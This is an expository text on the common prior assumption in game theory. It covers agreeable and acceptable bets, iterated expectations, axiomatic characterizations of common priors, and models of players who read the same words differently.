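Even if every pair of players has a common prior, there may be no prior common to all of them. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) gives an example with three players. The first player's beliefs require states a and b to be equally probable, the second's require b and c to be equally probable, and the third's require a to be three times as probable as c. We can model this with players who each know when one particular state is true but cannot tell the other two apart.

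Any two of these players have a common prior. The prior for players 1 and 2 gives each state a probability of 1/3. The prior for players 1 and 3 gives a, b and c the probabilities 3/7, 3/7 and 1/7, and the prior for players 2 and 3 gives them 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Comprehensive agreement therefore holds for each pair, and no pair has an agreeable bet. But all three players together have no common prior, and they have an agreeable bet.

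| State | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff | Player 3's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | −13 | 2 | 11 |
| b | 17 | −19 | 2 |
| c | 2 | 23 | −25 |

Every player expects to gain 2 in every state. In states a and c, for example, player 3 assigns probability 3/4 to a and 1/4 to c, and so expects a gain of (3 × 11 − 25)/4 = 2.

Samet proves the theorem for any number of players, n, by separating two other sets. One contains every list (x_1, …, x_n) in which x_i is a prior for player i, and the other contains every list (p, …, p) that repeats a single distribution. The sets overlap exactly when the players have a common prior. If the sets do not overlap, the function that separates them gives a payoff function for each player. Samet then adjusts these functions so that they sum to zero in every state and each player always expects a gain.

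Bonanno and Nehring call the absence of such a bet *expectation consistency*. Their results on quasi-consistency and strong consistency hold for any number of players if this condition replaces comprehensive agreement. They find it less satisfactory to interpret than comprehensive agreement. In a bet among three players, each player expects a gain on a different quantity, so we cannot describe the absence of such a bet as agreement about a single quantity. Bonanno and Nehring leave open whether expectation consistency makes sense without reference to an earlier stage.

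### Acceptable bets

A bet is *acceptable* if no player expects a loss in any state and at least one player expects a gain in some state. Every agreeable bet is acceptable, but some acceptable bets are not agreeable, so the absence of acceptable bets is a stronger condition than the absence of agreeable ones. It corresponds to a common prior that gives positive probability to every cell of every player's partition.

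In the earlier spelling example, player 1 knows whether the name is "Harsaniy" (state a) or "Harsanyi" (state b), and player 2 is always certain of a. They have a common prior, so there is no agreeable bet. But suppose player 2 promises to pay player 1 one unit if the name is "Harsanyi". Player 2 is certain of never having to pay, so expects no loss, while player 1 expects to gain one unit at b and nothing at a. The bet is acceptable, and the players' only common prior assigns probability zero to player 1's cell {b}.

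The same kind of bet is possible whenever one player is certain, in some state, that a statement is true and that another player is certain it is false. The second player promises the first player one unit if the statement is true and the second player is certain it is false. The second player always gives this combination probability zero, so never expects a loss.

If a common prior gives every cell positive probability, we can again average each player's expected payoffs over the cells. For an acceptable bet, no average is negative, and a player who expects a gain somewhere has a positive average. The averages would then have a positive sum, although the payoffs sum to zero in every state. For the converse, Morris uses Farkas' lemma, a theorem about systems of linear inequalities. It implies that unless there is an acceptable bet, there are a distribution ν and a positive number λ_i(C)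 for each player i and cell C, such that

ν(ω) = λ_i(C) × (player i's posterior probability of ω)

for every state ω in C. Summing over the states in C shows that λ_i(C) is the prior probability of C, so ν is a common prior that gives every cell positive probability.

Hellman and Pintér explain that, geometrically, an agreeable bet between two players is a plane with a gap between it and each prior set. The plane for an acceptable bet can touch the prior sets but cannot contain both of them. In the spelling example, the plane touches both prior sets at the one point they share.

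### Asking what the other player would say

The absence of an agreeable bet proves that there is a common prior but does not identify it. *Iterated Expectations and Common Priors* (Samet 1998) gives a test that also identifies it. Suppose we ask Eve what return she expects on IBM stock, then Adam what he expects Eve's answer to be, then Eve what she expects Adam's answer to be, and so on. We get a second sequence of answers by starting with Adam. Assume that there is a single component and that every posterior gives positive probability to every state in its cell. Samet proves that each sequence converges to a number that is common knowledge, and that Adam and Eve have a common prior exactly when, for every quantity we might ask about, both sequences converge to the same number. That number is the quantity's expected value under the common prior.

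In Gul's example, if the quantity is 1 when the state is τ and 0 otherwise, the first answer is a player's probability for τ.

| Round | Beginning with player 1 | Beginning with player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Player 1: 0.5 if it is raining, 0 if it is dry | Player 2: 0.4 at τ and γ, 0 at β and δ |
| 2 | Player 2: 0.2 at τ and γ, 0.25 at β and δ | Player 1: 0.2 everywhere |
| 3 | Player 1: 0.225 everywhere | Player 2: 0.2 everywhere |

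In round 2 of the sequence that begins with player 1, for example, player 2 at τ gives rain a probability of 0.4 and so expects player 1's answer to be 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. Both sequences are constant from round 3 on, at 0.225 and 0.2, so the players have no common prior. If we ask about rain instead, both sequences reach 0.45, so the choice of quantity matters. Samet points out that it is enough to test each state separately, because any quantity is a weighted sum of the single-state quantities and its expectation is the same weighted sum of their expectations.

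If we do this for all four states, the sequences that begin with player 1 give τ, β, γ and δ the values 0.225, 0.225, 0.275 and 0.275. The sequences that begin with player 2 give them 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 and 0.25. The first list is a prior probability distribution for player 1, and the second is one for player 2. The expected value of Y is 0.11 under the first and 0.12 under the second.

When the players do have a common prior, the sequences may take longer to settle. In the card example, player 1's probability for a red card is 1/2 everywhere, so the sequence starting with player 1 is constant. In the sequence starting with player 2, the first answer is 1/3 at α, β and γ and 1 at δ. Player 1 then expects this answer to be 1/3 in the cell {α, β} and 2/3 in {γ, δ}. Player 1's next answers in these cells are 4/9 and 5/9, followed by 13/27 and 14/27. The gap between the cells shrinks to a third of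 its size each time, and both answers approach 1/2, the probability of red under the dealer's distribution.

Samet's proof treats each player's posteriors as a matrix M_i, in which the row for a state lists the probabilities the player holds there. If a quantity f is written as a column of values, M_i f is the column of player i's expectations of f. The sequence that begins with player 1 is M_1 f, M_2 M_1 f, M_1 M_2 M_1 f, and so on. Each round replaces the values with averages of earlier values, so the highest can never rise and the lowest can never fall. After enough rounds, the value at each state is an average that puts at least some positive weight ε on the earlier value at every state, so the gap between highest and lowest is at most 1 − 2ε times what it was. The gap therefore shrinks to zero, and the sequence converges to a single number for each f. This number is the expected value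 of f under some distribution π_1, which, written as a row, satisfies π_1 M_2 M_1 = π_1.

Players know their own expectations, so taking the same player's expectation twice changes nothing and M_1 M_1 = M_1. With two players, multiplying the equation for π_1 by M_1 on the right therefore gives π_1 M_1 = π_1, so π_1 is a prior for player 1. Similarly, the sequences that begin with player 2 define a prior π_2 for player 2. If the two limits are equal for every f, then π_1 = π_2, and this distribution is a common prior. Conversely, if ν is a common prior, then ν M_1 = ν and ν M_2 = ν, so the expected value of the answers under ν is the same in every round. Since the limit is a constant, it equals the expected value of f under ν.

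This also gives another proof of Aumann's theorem. If it is common knowledge that the players give an event the probabilities q_1 and q_2, every term of the sequence that begins with player 1 is q_1, and every term of the other is q_2. With a common prior the limits are equal, so q_1 = q_2. For more than two players, Samet allows any order of questions in which each player is asked infinitely often, and a common prior exists exactly when, for every quantity, all these orders lead to the same limit. Hellman (2011), in *Iterated expectations, compact spaces, and common priors*, observes that we can compute the prior with standard numerical methods, because π_1 and π_2 are the long-run distributions of random processes called Markov chains.

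Samet notes that the results fail if players may give probability zero to states in their own cells. Suppose there are three states, s, t and x. Player 1 has the cells {s, x} and {t}, and is certain of s in the first. Player 2 has the cells {t, x} and {s}, and is certain of t in the first. Giving s and t probability 1/2 each yields a common prior that even gives every cell positive probability. Let f be 1 at s and 0 elsewhere, and suppose the state is x. Player 1 is asked for the expectation of f, and then the players take turns giving their expectation of the other's previous answer. Player 1 is certain of s and answers 1. Player 2 is certain of t, where player 1 would answer 0, and so answers 0. Player 1 is certain of s, where player 2 would know the state and answer 1, and so answers 1 again. The answers alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

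## Which formulas a common prior makes valid

The tests for a common prior use payoffs and expectations that we assign to states from outside the structure, but the formal language can describe a state only through basic statements and the players' knowledge and beliefs. An assumption makes a formula valid by excluding every structure in which the formula is false at some state. To show that an assumption makes no new formulas valid, we take any structure in which a formula is false at some state and turn it into one that satisfies the assumption and in which the formula is still false at some state.

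### Formulas about knowledge alone

Even the strongest version of the common prior assumption makes no new formulas about knowledge alone valid. The truth of a formula built only from basic statements, "not", "and", K_i and C_G depends on the partitions and on π, but not on anybody's probabilities. By a standard result, if such a formula of length n is false at some state of some structure, it is also false at some state of a structure with at most 2^n states. We can give each of the m states in this finite structure a prior probability of 1/m and let every player condition on their own cell. This changes only the posteriors, so the formula is still false at that state, and the structure now has a common prior that gives every state positive probability.

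Whatever a player knows is true, so K_1p ∧ K_2¬p is false at every state of every structure. Players can disagree only in the probabilities they assign. This includes their beliefs, since believing something means assigning it probability one.

### A separate prior for each player

Halpern and Kets prove in their 2012 paper that assuming each player has a private prior makes no additional formulas about probability and common belief valid. Such a formula is valid in all common-interpretation structures exactly when it is valid in those where beliefs are prior-generated and each cell has a describing formula built only from basic statements, "not" and "and". In the card example, the basic statement q, "the card is α or β", describes player 1's cell {α, β}.

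One step of Halpern and Kets's proof relies on the false claim that a component contains only countably many cells. They start from a state where the formula is false, discard everything outside its component, and add a new basic statement for each cell. They need the claim because they have only countably many basic statements. For a counterexample, suppose that the state can be any number between 0 and 1, that player 1 learns nothing, and that player 2 learns the number. Player 1's single cell joins all the numbers into one component, and player 2 has a separate cell for every number, so the component has uncountably many cells.

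The theorem is still true, because a formula that is false in such a structure is also false in a finite one. To build the finite structure, we list the formula and all its parts. For each part of the form CB_Gψ, we add B_i(ψ ∧ CB_Gψ) and its parts for each player i in G. Two states are of the same *kind* if the same formulas on the list are true at both. The kinds are the states of the new structure, and a list of n formulas gives at most 2^n of them. Two kinds are in the same cell for player i if they agree on all of player i's probability formulas on the list. Player i's posterior in a cell is an average of posteriors that player i holds at old states of the kinds in that cell. We include enough of these posteriors that the average gives positive probability to every kind that has positive probability under any of player i's posteriors at those states.

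The old posteriors for one cell all satisfy the same linear inequalities from the list, so their average does too. Every formula on the list therefore keeps its truth value. The new structure has finitely many cells, so there are enough basic statements to name them, and the recipe for building a prior from posteriors works for each player. In the example with the number, if player 1's distribution is uniform and the only basic statement is that the number is at most 1/3, there are just two cells. Player 1 gives them probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, and player 2 knows which one contains the number.

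The repair also requires that every player can assign a probability to each kind. A3 gives a player a probability for each single cell of another player. But a formula about player 2's beliefs may be true on a union of uncountably many of player 2's cells, and A3 does not guarantee that player 1 has a probability for that union. Fagin and Halpern have a separate condition for this. *Probability in Epistemic Knowledge*, Perry's summary of their paper, lists it as MEAS, which requires that the set of states where a formula is true always has a probability.

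### The first new formulas

Suppose that p is true at state a and false at state b, and that neither of two players can tell the states apart. Player 1 is certain of a and player 2 is certain of b. B_1p ∧ B_2¬p is true at both states, so the players' disagreement is common belief. Each player has a private prior, which is simply their posterior. The formula

¬CB_G(B_1p ∧ B_2¬p),

where G contains both players, is therefore not valid under private priors. It means that it is not common belief that player 1 believes p and player 2 believes not p.

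Halpern and Kets list this formula as valid for players with a common prior and a common interpretation, and derive it from Aumann's theorem. It is valid if the common prior gives positive probability to every belief-closed set, but not under their own component version, as the earlier four-state example of commonly believed disagreement shows. The component version does make the formula valid if we replace common belief with common knowledge.

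The component version also rules out less extreme disagreements. For every statement φ and rational number b, it implies that players cannot have common knowledge that player 1 gives φ a probability above b and player 2 gives it a probability of at most b. But even all these formulas together do not express the common prior assumption. In Gul's example about the weather, the players have no common prior, yet no event and no b separate their probabilities in this way. Their only commonly known disagreement is about expected values, so we need a formula about expectations.

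### Axioms for knowledge and probability

A proof system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further formulas from them. It is *sound* for a class of structures if it proves only formulas that are valid in the class, and *complete* if it proves all such formulas. Fagin and Halpern's system has the following axioms and rules.

- *Propositional logic*: all formulas that are true by virtue of "not" and "and" alone, such as ¬(p ∧ ¬p), and the rule that we may infer ψ from φ and φ ⇒ ψ.
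- *Knowledge*: K_iφ ∧ K_i(φ ⇒ ψ) ⇒ K_iψ, K_iφ ⇒ φ, K_iφ ⇒ K_iK_iφ, and ¬K_iφ ⇒ K_i¬K_iφ, with the rule that if we have proved φ, we may infer K_iφ.
- *Probability*: pr_i(φ) ≥ 0, pr_i(true) = 1, and pr_i(φ ∧ ψ) + pr_i(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = pr_i(φ). Equivalent formulas have equal probabilities.
- *Linear inequalities*: we may reorder the terms of an inequality, add or drop terms with coefficient zero, multiply an inequality by a positive number, and add two inequalities. Any sum is at least b or at most b, and if it is at least b, it is greater than every number below b.

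These axioms allow a player's probabilities to be unrelated to the player's knowledge. We connect them by adding K_iφ ⇒ pr_i(φ) = 1, which corresponds to A1, and φ ⇒ K_iφ whenever φ is one of player i's own probability formulas or the negation of one, which corresponds to A2. For common knowledge, we add the axiom that if φ is common knowledge, everyone knows both φ and that φ is common knowledge. We also add a rule of induction: if we have proved that φ implies that everyone knows φ ∧ ψ, we may infer that φ implies that ψ is common knowledge.

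For example, the formula K_1(p ⇒ q) ⇒ pr_1(q) − pr_1(p) ≥ 0 is provable. Suppose player 1 knows p ⇒ q. By the first connecting axiom, p ⇒ q has probability one, so p ∧ ¬q has probability zero. Additivity then gives pr_1(p) = pr_1(p ∧ q) + pr_1(p ∧ ¬q) = pr_1(p ∧ q) ≤ pr_1(q), where the last step uses additivity again.

Fagin and Halpern also consider an axiom under which all players have the same probabilities at any given state. This is much stronger than assuming a common prior. The players in the card example have a common prior but assign different probabilities to a red card.

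To prove completeness, we show that any formula θ the axioms cannot refute is true at some state of some structure. Pacuit and Sack (2009), in *Reasoning with Probabilities*, sketch a version of the proof for knowledge and probability without the two connecting axioms. We list the parts of θ and their negations. The states are the largest collections of formulas from this list that the axioms cannot refute. Each state contains finitely many probability formulas for each player, which form a system of linear inequalities for that player's posterior. If the system had no solution, we could multiply and add the inequalities to get an impossible one, such as 0 ≥ 1. The axioms for inequalities allow every step of this calculation, so they would refute the collection. The system therefore has a solution, which we use as the posterior. For the structures in this report, the posterior must also assign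 probability 1 to the player's cell and be the same throughout it. The two connecting axioms let us choose such a posterior.

Completeness holds only for single formulas. For example, the infinite list pr_1(p) < 1/2, pr_1(p) ≥ 0.4, pr_1(p) ≥ 0.49, pr_1(p) ≥ 0.499 and so on cannot all be true, but any finite part of it can. Since a proof uses only finitely many premises, no ordinary proof system can derive a contradiction from the list. Heifetz and Mongin conclude, in a paper for the seventh conference on Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, that the most we can hope for is a system that proves every valid formula. *A First-Order Logic for Reasoning about Knowledge and Probability* (2019) describes a system that also handles infinite lists, but only by allowing rules with infinitely many premises.

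### The axiom against disagreement in expectation

Halpern's key axiom in *Characterizing the Common Prior Assumption* excludes common knowledge of a disagreement in expectation. We can write such an axiom for two players as follows. Choose formulas φ_1, …, φ_k and rational numbers a_1, …, a_k and b, and let X be the quantity that adds up a_j for every φ_j that is true. Player i's expected value of X is then a_1 pr_i(φ_1) + … + a_k pr_i(φ_k), and the axiom is

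¬C_G(a_1 pr_1(φ_1) + … + a_k pr_1(φ_k) > b ∧ a_1 pr_2(φ_1) + … + a_k pr_2(φ_k) ≤ b).

Every choice of formulas and numbers gives one instance of the axiom. With a single formula φ and a_1 = 1, we get the earlier formulas about disagreement over a probability. Aumann's theorem follows from these, since if it were common knowledge that the players gave φ two different probabilities, we could choose a b between them and contradict the formula for that b.

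Gul's example violates another instance. Let r be the statement that it is raining, and let l be the formula pr_2(r) = 2/5, which is true at τ and γ only. The formulas r ∧ l, r ∧ ¬l, ¬r ∧ l and ¬r ∧ ¬l therefore single out τ, β, γ and δ. For the coefficients we can use player 1's payoffs in the bet from the last section:

Suppose a bet pays 23 if r and l both hold, −21 if only r holds, −17 if only l holds, and 19 if neither holds. If players 1 and 2 share a common prior, it cannot be common knowledge in a group G containing them that player 1 assigns the bet a positive expected value and player 2 does not. The corresponding valid formula is: ¬C_G(23 pr_1(r ∧ l) − 21 pr_1(r ∧ ¬l) − 17 pr_1(¬r ∧ l) + 19 pr_1(¬r ∧ ¬l) > 0 ∧ 23 pr_2(r ∧ l) − 21 pr_2(r ∧ ¬l) − 17 pr_2(¬r ∧ l) + 19 pr_2(¬r ∧ ¬l) ≤ 0).

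Each player expects to gain 1 from this bet at every state, so player 1's sum is always 1 and player 2's is always −1. Both inequalities are therefore common knowledge, and this instance is false throughout the structure. The instance needs only one basic statement, r, because player 2's beliefs provide the other distinction between the states.

For n players, we choose a separate list of coefficients for each player, such that the players' coefficients for any one formula add up to zero. Write t_i for the resulting sum for player i, a_i1 pr_i(φ_1) + … + a_ik pr_i(φ_k). The axiom is

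¬C_G(t_1 > 0 ∧ t_2 ≥ 0 ∧ … ∧ t_n ≥ 0).

The coefficients describe a zero-sum bet, and t_i is player i's expected payoff. In the earlier example of three players with the states a, b and c, let u, v and w be basic statements that are true only at a, only at b and only at c. The formula inside C_G is then

−13 pr_1(u) + 17 pr_1(v) + 2 pr_1(w) > 0 ∧ 2 pr_2(u) − 19 pr_2(v) + 23 pr_2(w) ≥ 0 ∧ 11 pr_3(u) + 2 pr_3(v) − 25 pr_3(w) ≥ 0.

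Each of the three sums is 2 at every state, so this instance of the axiom is false. Every instance of the two-player axiom is true there, because any two of the players have a common prior.

The axiom is sound under the component version. If the formula inside C_G were common knowledge, we could average the players' expected payoffs over a component, as in the proof that a common prior rules out agreeable bets. Player 1's average would be positive and nobody's would be negative, but the averages must add up to zero.

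### Why one axiom is enough

Halpern proved that the axioms for knowledge and probability, together with the axiom against disagreement in expectation, are complete for structures with a common prior. We can see why no further axiom is needed by repeating the construction of a finite structure, this time looking for a single prior ν instead of a separate posterior for each cell.

Suppose that neither of two players has any information, and that the formulas to be made true are pr_1(p) ≥ 2/3 and pr_2(p) ≤ 1/3. Let x be the prior probability of p and y that of ¬p. The first formula requires x ≥ 2/3 × (x + y), or

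x/3 − 2y/3 ≥ 0.

We can read the left side as a bet in which player 1 wins a third of a unit if p is true and loses two thirds if it is false. Player 1 expects no loss from it. The second formula similarly gives player 2 a bet in which player 2 loses two thirds if p is true and wins a third if it is false. Together, the players lose a third of a unit whether or not p is true, so no prior can make both bets acceptable. If we give each player back a sixth, the bets become zero-sum. Player 1 now wins 1/2 if p is true and loses 1/2 otherwise, player 2 has the other side, and each expects a gain of at least 1/6. An instance of the axiom rules out common knowledge that both players expect these gains.

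The general argument works in the same way. In a finite structure, each formula about player i's probabilities in a cell gives a linear inequality in the prior probabilities of the states, which corresponds to a bet from which player i expects no loss. If no prior satisfies all the inequalities, then by the theorem we used to find acceptable bets, some combination of the players' bets loses money in every state. Dividing the lost money among the players gives a zero-sum bet from which everyone always expects a gain. Since each state is a collection of formulas, the language can express the payoffs as sums, and we can prove by the rule of induction that it is common knowledge that one of these states is the true one. The axiom then refutes the formula we began with. So if the axioms do not refute a formula, the inequalities have a solution, which is a common prior. Strict inequalities, such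 as pr_1(p) > 2/3, require more care, because they may become equalities in a limit of solutions.

Halpern states the axiom for common knowledge. According to Halpern and Kets, a similar result holds for common belief. As with the first formula about disagreement, the common-belief result requires the common prior to give positive probability to every belief-closed set. If the prior must give positive probability to every cell, another family of formulas becomes valid. These formulas rule out acceptable bets, so if it is common belief that nobody expects a loss from a zero-sum bet, then nobody expects a gain from it.

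### Frames with and without a common prior

A logical axiom can characterize an assumption in two ways. The proof system can prove exactly the formulas that are valid under the assumption, or the axiom can distinguish the individual frames that satisfy the assumption from those that don't. A *frame* is a structure without the rule π that specifies where the basic statements are true, and a formula is valid in a frame if it is valid whatever rule we add. A set of formulas distinguishes frames with a common prior from the rest if all of the formulas are valid in every frame with a common prior, and in every other frame at least one of them is false under some π.

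This definition uses frames because a structure's rule π can make an axiom true even when the frame lacks the property the axiom is meant to express. If we add to Gul's frame a rule that makes r true at every state, then every player gives r probability one everywhere, and every formula has the same truth value at all four states. All instances of the axiom are then true, although there is no common prior. Halpern notes a similar limitation for K_iφ ⇒ φ, the axiom that whatever players know is true. In a model that does not use partitions, this axiom may be true at every state even if a player fails to consider the actual state possible. It is valid in the frame only if, at every state, the player considers that state possible.

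Among finite frames, the axiom against disagreement in expectation distinguishes those with a common prior from those without one. By soundness, every instance of the axiom is valid in a frame with a common prior. If a finite frame has no common prior under the component version, then one of its components has no common prior, and that component has an agreeable bet. We choose a rule π that gives each state in the component its own basic statement, and we use the payoffs as coefficients. If the payoffs are irrational, we can replace them with nearby rational numbers, because every player's expected gain is strictly positive. The resulting instance of the axiom is false.

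Halpern proved that no formulas in the language distinguish infinite frames with a common prior from those without one. For example, the following frame has no common prior, yet every formula that is valid in all frames with a common prior is also valid in it. The states are the whole numbers, positive, negative and zero. Player 1 cannot tell 0 from 1, 2 from 3, −2 from −1 and so on. Player 2 cannot tell 1 from 2, 3 from 4, −1 from 0 and so on. Each player always gives probability 1/2 to each of the two numbers they cannot tell apart. A common prior would have to give every number the same probability, but then the probabilities would sum to zero or infinity instead of 1.

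Now suppose we add any rule π, and some formula built from basic statements, probabilities, knowledge and common knowledge is true at some number. As before, we sort the numbers into finitely many kinds, according to which parts of the formula are true there. We calculate each kind's share of the numbers from −L to L, and let L grow through a sequence of values along which all the shares converge. The limiting shares form a probability distribution over the kinds, which is our common prior.

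The prior generates suitable posteriors because all but at most two of the cells that overlap the range from −L to L lie entirely inside it. Conditioning the limiting shares on one of player i's new cells therefore gives an average of player i's posteriors in the old cells. Only finitely many posteriors over the kinds occur, so the average satisfies the same inequalities, including the strict ones. A cell whose limiting share is zero can keep one of its old posteriors, since a common prior puts no constraint on it. The formula is true in the resulting finite structure, which satisfies the component version. So every formula that is true somewhere in the infinite frame, under any π, is also true somewhere in a structure with a common prior, and a formula that is valid under the common prior assumption is never false in the infinite frame.

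This argument relies on cells with prior probability zero. If every cell must have positive probability, a formula can separate this frame from those with a common prior. Suppose player 2 pays player 1 one unit at every even number up to 0, and player 1 pays player 2 one unit at every odd number below 0. Nobody ever expects a loss, since expected payments are zero in every cell except player 1's {0, 1}, where player 1 expects to gain half a unit. A formula can describe this bet using one basic statement for "even" and one for "at most 0", and no such bet is possible under a common prior that gives every cell positive probability.

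Halpern's axiom system is sound and complete for both finite and infinite structures with a common prior, even though formulas cannot pick out the infinite frames that have one. This is possible because completeness depends only on which formulas can be true somewhere in the class. Including infinite structures adds no such formulas, since the axioms are sound for them too and any formula the axioms do not refute is already true in some finite structure with a common prior. Completeness does not require every frame outside the class to violate an axiom, and no formula in the language shows that the frame of whole numbers lacks a common prior.

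A review of *Characterizing the Common Prior Assumption* compares such frames to nonstandard models of the real numbers, which differ from the real numbers but satisfy every law of the real numbers that a certain formal language can express. The reviewer suggests that the choice of characterization depends on what we start from. If we have a particular frame, we can ask whether formulas distinguish it from frames with a common prior. If we know only some facts about the players, such as that they have no common knowledge of disagreement, the axioms are more useful, because we can derive consequences from those facts without knowing the frame.

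## When players read the same words differently

So far, every formula has had a single meaning because all players took each basic statement to be true in the same states. Suppose the card at γ in the card example is orange, and player 2 counts orange as red while player 1 does not. Player 1 then takes p, "the card is red", to be true at α and δ, while player 2 takes it to be true at α, γ and δ. Their information and posteriors are the same as before. At α, player 2 still gives α, β and γ a probability of 1/3 each, so player 2 gives p a probability of 1/3 under player 1's reading and 2/3 under player 2's own.

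Halpern and Kets make truth depend on both the player and the state. A basic statement is true at ω according to player i if that player's rule π_i makes it true there, and "not" and "and" work as usual within one player's reading. T_i(φ) is the set of states where φ is true according to player i. At a state ω, player i can evaluate a formula about player j's probabilities, pr_j(φ) ≥ b, in two ways.

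- Under *outermost scope*, the formula is true according to i if player j's posterior μ_j,ω gives T_i(φ) a probability of at least b.
- Under *innermost scope*, it is true according to i if μ_j,ω gives T_j(φ) a probability of at least b.

The formula B_jφ, "j believes φ", is the case where b is 1, and common belief is defined from it as before. At α, player 1 takes player 2's probability for p to be 1/3 under outermost scope and 2/3 under innermost scope.

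The names refer to whose reading of a basic statement applies in a nested formula. Suppose player 1 evaluates B_2B_3p. Under outermost scope, player 1's reading of p applies, because player 1 is outside the whole formula. Under innermost scope, player 3's reading applies, because player 3's belief is the one next to p. Under innermost scope, all players therefore agree about any formula that describes somebody's probabilities or a common belief. They can differ only over basic statements outside every belief.

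Outermost scope suits players who never consider that anyone could read a statement differently. Innermost scope suits players who know that others may do so. Some situations are mixed. For example, a politician may know that different voters will understand a promise differently, while each voter sees only one meaning. Halpern and Kets point out in *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* that innermost scope can also represent the naive player, as someone who considers possible only states in which everyone reads the words the way that player does.

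### Agreeing to disagree about a word

Players with a common prior can agree to disagree even in a model with one state, to which the prior gives probability one. Suppose player 1 takes p to be true in that state and player 2 takes it to be false. Under innermost scope, player 1 believes p, player 2 believes ¬p, and both facts are common belief. They are even common knowledge, although K_1p ∧ K_2¬p is false in every structure with a common interpretation. The proof of the agreement theorem fails here because it uses the same event for both players, but T_1(p) is the whole state space and T_2(p) is empty.

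Under outermost scope, neither player notices a disagreement. According to player 1, it is common belief that p is true, and according to player 2, it is common belief that p is false. Halpern and Kets think this happens fairly often.

The two players use p for two different statements, but they do not disagree about the world, which has only one possible state. Halpern and Kets make this explicit by replacing p with the separate statements (p, 1) and (p, 2), where (p, i) means "p as player i reads it" and everyone reads (p, i) alike. The states, partitions and posteriors stay the same, and every formula evaluated under either scope has a translation that is true in the same states. For example, when player 1 evaluates B_2p, it becomes B_2(p, 1) under outermost scope and B_2(p, 2) under innermost scope. In the one-state model, both players then believe (p, 1) and reject (p, 2), so they agree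 about everything.

The new language can also express beliefs about meaning. For example, B_1((p, 1) ⇔ (p, 2)), where ⇔ stands for "if and only if", means that player 1 believes both players read p the same way. Halpern and Kets nevertheless keep the ambiguous language, because it describes a situation as the players would. Guerdjikova, Piermont and Quiggin (2025), in *Do You Know What I Mean?*, study the harder case in which speakers have different languages, no common state space is given, and a statement may have only approximate translations.

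If players seldom read a statement differently, they can openly disagree about it only a little. Let φ be a formula built from basic statements, "not" and "and". Halpern and Kets call φ *ε-ambiguous* if the states where some players take it to be true and others take it to be false have a total prior probability of at most ε. Suppose that all states form one component and have positive prior probability, and that, under innermost scope, it is common belief that player 1's probability for φ is below b and player 2's is above b′. Averaging player 1's posteriors over all of player 1's cells shows that T_1(φ), the set of states where player 1 takes φ to be true, has a prior probability below b. Similarly, T_2(φ) has a prior probability above b′. The two sets differ only in states where one player takes φ to be true and the other takes it to be false, so b′ cannot exceed b + ε.

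With the orange card, only γ is in dispute, so ε is 1/4. If player 2 learned nothing about the card, player 1 would always give p a probability of 1/2 and player 2 would always give it 3/4. These probabilities are as far apart as the bound allows. In the one-state model, ε is 1, so the bound allows any disagreement.

Halpern and Kets state this bound without requiring every state to have positive prior probability, and without that requirement it can fail. In the earlier four-state example of commonly believed disagreement, nothing is ambiguous, so ε is 0, yet the players disagree completely.

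### Information that comes in words

So far the players have understood one another's partitions perfectly, even when they misread one another's words. This assumption is hard to defend if the information itself comes in words. Suppose player 2 is told that a car is red. If player 1 applies "red" to different cars than player 2 does, player 1 may be wrong about which states player 2 has ruled out.

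To model this, Halpern and Kets describe the information that player i receives at ω by a formula φ_i,ω. It is built only from basic statements, using "not" and "and". If it could mention beliefs, the definition would be circular, because the players' beliefs depend on the formula. Halpern and Kets keep condition A4, which gives each player a probability for every basic statement as that player reads it, and add three conditions.

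- A5: player i's cell at ω is the set of states where φ_i,ω is true according to i. In symbols, Π_i(ω) = T_i(φ_i,ω).
- A6: for all players i and j, the sets T_j(φ_i,ω) for the different states ω form a partition, and each state ω belongs to its own set T_j(φ_i,ω).
- A6′: the same, but only for j = i.

A6 applies to outermost scope, where player j interprets the descriptions of player i's information in j's own way. It requires that the descriptions, as j interprets them, still divide up the states, and that i never receives a description that is false according to j. Without A6, the set T_j(φ_i,ω) could be empty, and j might then suspect that i uses the words differently, which players under outermost scope never suspect. Innermost scope needs only A6′. *A logic for reasoning about ambiguity* drops A6′ as a separate condition because A6′ follows from A5.

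A4 is slightly too weak for outermost scope. Player 1 needs to know player 2's probability for p as player 1 reads it, but A4 gives player 2 a probability only for p as player 2 reads it. This is not a problem if there are finitely many states and every set of them has a probability.

To find player 2's probability for a formula ψ, player 1 now conditions player 2's prior ν_2 on the information player 2 received. Under outermost scope, player 1 uses player 1's own reading throughout, and the result is

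ν_2(T_1(ψ) | T_1(φ_2,ω)).

Under innermost scope, the posterior that player 1 attributes to player 2 is ν_2(T_2(ψ) | T_2(φ_2,ω)). By A5, T_2(φ_2,ω) is player 2's actual cell, so this is player 2's actual posterior, just as before.

Under outermost scope, the model must specify the prior. Suppose somebody picks one of four cars, numbered 1 to 4. Player 2 hears "scarlet" if it is car 1 or 2 and "burgundy" if it is car 3 or 4. Player 2 uses the words this way too, so player 2's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and player 2 considers the two cars in each cell equally likely. Player 1 uses both words for any shade of red and takes both to be true of all four cars, so player 1 thinks player 2 learns nothing from either word.

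Let r be the statement that the car is 1 or 2, which both players interpret the same way. Player 2's probability for r is 1 after "scarlet" and 0 after "burgundy". Player 1 calculates this probability by conditioning player 2's prior on all four cars, which leaves the prior unchanged.

| Player 2's prior for cars 1, 2, 3, 4 | Player 2's posteriors | Player 2's probability for r, according to player 1 |
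|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 1/2 for each car in the cell | 1/2 |
| 1/8, 1/8, 3/8, 3/8 | 1/2 for each car in the cell | 1/4 |

Both priors generate the same posteriors, but pr_2(r) = 1/2 is true according to player 1 under one of them and false under the other. The weights the prior gives to player 2's two cells matter here because player 1 conditions on a set that contains both, which never happens with a common interpretation.

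### Hearing the same word

*Ambiguous Language and Common Priors* applies innermost scope to players who receive the same message. In the main example, two players look at a car whose colour has one of three wavelengths. Player 1 calls the car burgundy if its wavelength is between 399 and 404 nanometres, and player 2 does if it is between 401 and 406. Each player calls wavelengths below their own range rosewood and those above it scarlet.

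| State | Wavelength in nanometres | Player 1 sees | Player 2 sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| ω1 | 400 | Burgundy | Rosewood |
| ω2 | 403 | Burgundy | Burgundy |
| ω3 | 405 | Scarlet | Burgundy |

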